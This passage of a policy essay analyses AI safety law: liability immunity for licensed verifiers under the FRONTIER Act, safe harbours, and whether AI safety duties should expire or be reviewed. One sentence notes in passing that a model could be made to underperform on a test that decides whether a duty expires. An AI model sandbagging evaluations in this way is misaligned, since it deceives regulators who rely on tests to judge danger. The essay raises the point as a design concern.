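The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains the strongest protection of any of these laws and bills, but that protection is for the licensed verifiers who would assess the largest developers' safety measures. Under section 5(q), nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed while it had a licence. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so it would not cover a catastrophe that destroys only property. The victim would have to prove such misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

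The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. A victim has to show that the verifier acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no justification and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. A verifier that followed the regulations can't be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The victim also can't demand the verifier's documents, which hold most of the evidence, until the verifier has had a chance to get the case dismissed, so the victim would need strong evidence from elsewhere first. The bill lacks the fund that the 2005 law created to compensate some of the injured.

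Verifiers need some protection. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a client, and a disaster involving the client's model costs $10 billion. If a court held the verifier responsible for a tenth of the loss, it would owe $1 billion, or 200 years of fees from that client. Insurers would struggle to price that risk without knowing the chance of a disaster, and few competent people would start a verification business.

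The bill protects verifiers more than this argument requires. A verifier that carelessly missed an obvious danger would risk losing its licence, but section 5 sets no fine for verifiers. Since the July text lets developers choose their verifiers, a lenient verifier could gain clients without fearing a lawsuit. Congress could instead cap a careless verifier's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee. The verifier in the example could then lose up to $50 million, an insurable amount that is still large enough to make it careful.

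Developers get no comparable shield. The bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary negligence law, so victims could still sue the developer. The developer could cite a favourable assessment as evidence of care, and victims could cite a warning that the developer had ignored.

| Provision | Strength | Whom it protects | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as enacted | Evidence of care | Defendants that had an audit | Claims for harm |
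| EU harmonised standard | Rebuttable presumption | Providers that follow it | Regulators |
| EU Code of Practice | Accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption | Signatories | Regulators |
| Texas | Complete defence | Companies that discover their own violations | State penalties |
| Colorado, from 2027 | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Immunity, with a narrow exception | Licensed verifiers | Victims' claims |

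### What happened in cybersecurity and medicine

Cybersecurity law has similar safe harbours. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence against negligence claims over a data breach if their written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. Utah and Iowa passed similar laws. Connecticut's weaker 2021 version blocks only punitive damages, so customers can still recover their losses.

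These laws are popular with legislators, but their spread isn't evidence that they made companies more secure. To find out, a researcher would have to compare breaches at similar companies with and without the protection. That would be difficult because an Ohio company with customers in other states may be sued there, where its defence might not apply. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

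In the 1990s, Maine tried a safe harbour that let doctors in four specialties use compliance with official treatment guidelines as a defence against malpractice claims. The state's insurance bureau later found no measurable effect on the number of claims, the cost of settling them or insurance premiums. Medical guidelines rest on far more evidence than AI evaluations do, so a safe harbour for AI developers may not ease their fear of lawsuits much either.

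### Narrower shields

A shield can expire on a set date, so that developers don't stay protected after a test has become useless. The first version of SB 813 partly did this by ending each certifier's designation after three years. But three years spans several generations of frontier models, and a model's certificate should not remain valid after the test behind it stops being informative.

A law can also withhold protection from a developer that knew of a danger the standard didn't cover. This would deny protection to the fleet owner in the California committee's example, but it also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Colorado's new act has a similar exclusion, which lets the Attorney General refuse the 60-day period for correcting violations to companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For AI developers, the exclusion would work better alongside a duty to run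 specified tests and keep the results, so that a company couldn't keep its protection by failing to look for dangers.

Requiring developers to disclose contrary evidence would be even more useful. A developer would keep its shield only if it promptly told the regulator about any result suggesting that the approved test had missed something. Congress included a related condition in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology. Sellers lose their strongest protection if they gave the government false information through fraud or wilful misconduct. An AI developer's report would also help the regulator improve the standard years before a lawsuit would.

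Limiting the shield to government penalties leaves the incentive to take unmeasured precautions almost intact. In the example, the developer would still owe its victims $1 billion after a disaster, so the $2 million precaution would still save it $5 million. But such a shield is also a small reward for following the standard. New York and Illinois cap the penalty for a repeated violation at $3 million. If a disaster led to that penalty, protection against a 1% chance of paying it would be worth only $30,000, too little to persuade a developer to spend $0.5 million on a precaution it didn't already want.

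A drafter can also match the strength of the protection to the quality of the test. Keeping the required records can safely be a complete defence to a charge of not keeping them, because an inspector can check the whole duty. An evaluation for biological weapons should count only as evidence of care until outsiders have shown that it predicts something about real danger. The regulator could then raise it to a rebuttable presumption for biological risk only.

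## Should the duties expire unless renewed?

A sunset clause favours whoever gains if the legislature does nothing. Putting one on a safety duty therefore favours developers, because the duty lapses unless someone else persuades the legislature to renew it. Developers would have to do that persuading themselves to keep the protection of a safe harbour that was due to expire.

| What expires | If the legislature or regulator does nothing | Who has to push for renewal |
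|---|---|---|
| A safety duty | Developers no longer owe it | People who want the duty |
| An exemption or safe harbour | Developers lose their protection | Developers |
| A federal ban on state laws | States can regulate again | Developers that want a single national law |
| A regulation that fills in a broad statute | The statute remains, without the details | The regulator |

Congress often fails to act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (September 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

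### Three years in June, no limit in July

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would have ended most of its frontier AI provisions three years after enactment. Obernolte and Trahan wrote separate expiry clauses for the transparency duties, the power to write regulations under them, the outside audits, the override of state laws and the federal testing centre. The whistleblower protection had no end date.

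If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027, the law would have expired on 1 January 2030. Developers would have had a year to publish a framework and hire a verifier, so those duties would have applied for only two years. The centre's yearly reports to Congress would have been due by 1 January in 2028, 2029 and 2030. The first would have come too early to contain much about audits, and the third would have been due the day the law expired. Congress would have had to decide whether to renew the law mainly from the 2029 report, which would have covered about a year of audits. In Bennear's study of factories, the benefits of compulsory planning took about six years to fade, so two years of duties would not have shown whether the benefits of AI safety plans also fade.

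The separate clauses also meant that if Congress had extended the transparency section by changing only its final date, the power to write regulations would still have expired. Officials could then have made only "ministerial corrections", such as fixing a wrong cross-reference.

If Congress had renewed neither the federal duties nor the override, the state laws would have become enforceable again. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the override could have applied to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers that dislike dealing with several states would therefore have had a reason to support renewal. But they would have gained more if Congress had renewed the override and let the federal duties lapse. The draft could have prevented that with one clause ending the override whenever the duties ended.

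The time limit did not satisfy the override's opponents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" and argued that it would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) has no end date for either its duties or its override of state law. The June version would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while the July version would override only certain laws on catastrophic risk.

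A permanent override of state law is riskier than a permanent duty, because if the federal duties prove weak, states cannot try something stronger and show that it works.

### The case for an end date

AI laws go out of date quickly. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, describes how the drafters of the EU AI Act first aimed at finished systems, then added general-purpose models and a threshold based on training. Developers then began improving results by letting models compute for longer while answering. Leicht doubts that anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but supports transparency duties because they suit any kind of AI. An end date is therefore easier to justify for a required test than for a duty to report incidents.

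The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should usually prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. Temporary laws let them act early and use what they learn when deciding whether to renew. The drawback is the political effort of passing the law again each time.

An end date alone does not produce that knowledge. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule for a limited time, often to only some people, so that officials can compare results. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, but a regulator could experiment on releases by sending a second team of testers to a random half of them and counting the serious faults the first team missed.

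### What American states learned

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. These laws set end dates for state agencies, many of them licensing boards, and required a review before each renewal. In 1982 Common Cause, the advocacy group that had promoted the idea, reported that legislatures had abolished about a fifth of the roughly 1,500 agencies reviewed and changed about another third. Many of the abolished agencies were small or inactive.

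The reviews took a lot of legislators' and officials' time. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Texas kept its law and gave the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff. The commission estimates that its reviews have saved or raised more than $1 billion over four decades, far more than they cost.

The Texas record suggests that a sunset clause works best when the reviewer is well staffed, though savings are a poor measure of safety. The June draft would have ended the testing centre on the same day as the duties it was supposed to assess.

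### When renewal fails, and when it works

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, although both parties supported renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, would accept a long extension only if it included an amendment to restrict government pressure on social media companies. Congress has since relied on short extensions in funding bills.

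Congress has let the US cyber information-sharing law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026), and the campaign includes 35 industry groups (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026).

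The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought that the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers and that the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

An AI safety duty would have fewer powerful supporters, so a closer comparison is the federal programme that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to write and follow security plans against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to quick passage in the Senate and the programme expired. Inspectors could no longer enforce the plans, and two years later Congress still had not restored the programme.

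Renewal has gone better for the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions. Congress has renewed the arrangement about every five years, most recently in 2022, and used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA require safety studies after approval. If the arrangement lapsed, the FDA would lose staff and companies would wait longer for approvals, so both want to renew it. An AI law could copy this incentive by making something developers want, such as the override of state laws, expire at the same time as their duties.

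### What an end date can cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duty has a 60% chance of being useful and a 40% chance of being useless. A useful duty has a net benefit of 40 a year, and a useless one costs 10 a year. Suppose also that Congress would repeal a useless permanent duty only 20% of the time, while a sunset would always end it. Compared with a permanent duty, the sunset then saves an average of 0.4 × 0.8 × 10, or 3.2 a year.

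If Congress renews useful duties 90% of the time, the sunset also loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 40, or 2.4 a year, and is still worth having. At an 80% renewal rate, the loss is 4.8 and a permanent duty is better. The break-even rate is about 87%, and Congress's recent record gives little reason to expect a rate that high.

The calculation also assumes that Congress can recognise a useful duty. Suppose a duty halves the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 97% with the duty and 94% without it, so supporters and opponents could both cite those years as evidence for their side.

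Developers may also do less to comply with a duty that will end soon. A $30 million testing laboratory costs $3 million a year if the developer uses it for ten years, but $15 million a year if the developer needs it for only two. In the second case, hiring consultants temporarily looks better. Investors in verification companies face the same problem. But developers could not safely ignore the duty in its last months, because a general federal statute preserves penalties for breaches committed before a temporary law expires, unless that law provides otherwise.

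Each renewal also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without extending the state medical board, which licenses doctors, because politicians were bargaining over the extension in a dispute about property taxes and transgender people's access to toilets. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks help politicians extract campaign contributions. AI developers can afford to lobby at every renewal, while public interest in a risk may fade if it causes no visible harm.

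### Reviews without an end date

A legislature can require a review and leave the duty in force whatever happens.

| Subject of review | How often | What officials can change themselves |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: requirements for safety frameworks | Every year | The requirements |
| FRONTIER Act: computing and financial thresholds | Every two years | The thresholds, but only upwards |
| EU AI Act: list of high-risk uses | Every year | The list, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
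| EU AI Act: the whole law | By August 2029, then every four years | Nothing; the Commission can propose amendments |
| California SB 53: definitions of frontier models and developers | Every year, from January 2027 | Nothing; a state department advises the legislature |

A missed review leaves the old rules in place, which is safer than an accidental lapse but puts little pressure on anyone. The FRONTIER Act's threshold review is also one-sided. Under Obernolte's text, the Under Secretary must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted, but need not consider whether smaller developers have become dangerous. The June draft would have required yearly recommendations to Congress on gaps in the centre's legal powers and, much as California does, on the definitions. The July bill dropped both requirements. Restoring them would take little effort, and Congress would at least learn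 when a threshold had become too high.

### Changing what happens by default

A law can tie expiry to an official finding instead of a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders, letting the Secretary of Commerce renew a final order against a model only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. This is reasonable for an order that stops a company from using its product. But to renew an ordinary safety duty, the official would have to find that the duty still reduced a risk nobody can measure. If the law instead required a finding to end the duty, the duty might never end.

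Leicht's objection to laws that start on a condition also applies to duties that expire on one. A vague condition, such as an expert panel's judgement, leaves companies uncertain, while developers can manipulate a precise one by training for a test or having a model underperform on it. Expiry based on an official finding works better for a single test than for the whole duty, because an official can retire an obsolete test while the duty to test continues.

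Automatic renewal prevents accidental lapses. The EU AI Act gives the Commission power to adjust certain details, including the computing threshold, for five years from August 2024. That power renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. A legislature could similarly keep a required AI test in force until the regulator adopts a better one. To compare two tests, researchers could plant 40 known faults in copies of an open-weight model and count how many each test finds. The regulator would still need the power to suspend a misleading test before a replacement is ready.

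A legislature can also make a stricter duty apply if officials do nothing. In 1984 Congress banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land unless the EPA set treatment standards by certain dates, the last in May 1990. This gave companies that relied on landfills a reason to want the standards. The EPA issued the final set on time, though it allowed more time for some wastes because there were too few treatment plants.

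The threat of a bad default does not always make Congress act. In 2011 Congress scheduled broad spending cuts to force itself to agree on a budget plan, failed to agree, and let the cuts begin in 2013. A default for AI should therefore be one the country could tolerate. Congress would probably postpone a ban on every model that nobody has proved safe, as it postponed the car emission limits. Letting state laws apply again is a more believable threat, because the states have already written them and the largest developers are preparing to comply.
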